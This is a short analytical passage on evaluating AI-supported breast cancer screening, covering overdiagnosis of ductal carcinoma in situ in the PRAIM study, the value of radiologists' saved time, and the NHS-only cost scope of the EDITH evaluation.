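Counting cancers gives every cancer the same weight. In PRAIM, AI-supported reading found one more cancer per 1,000 women, but about 0.6 of that increase was ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that has not spread into surrounding tissue. Some of these cancers would never become invasive, and treating them does harm without any benefit. Missing one of those could be better for the woman than finding it, whereas missing an aggressive cancer could kill her.

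The studies also left out what radiologists could do with the time they saved. Gommers suggests that they could do other clinical work and shorten patients' waits. In a hospital with a long queue for biopsies, an hour saved could be worth much more than a radiologist's hourly pay because it could go to patients who are waiting. Similarly, when the benefits office's caseworkers are busy, one more referral takes time from other cases.

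EDITH will count only the NHS's costs. That excludes a woman's anxiety and lost working time after a false recall, and the losses she and her family bear from a late diagnosis. Clearing more exams can reduce false recalls but increases missed cancers, so these omissions could make the cut-off too high or too low.
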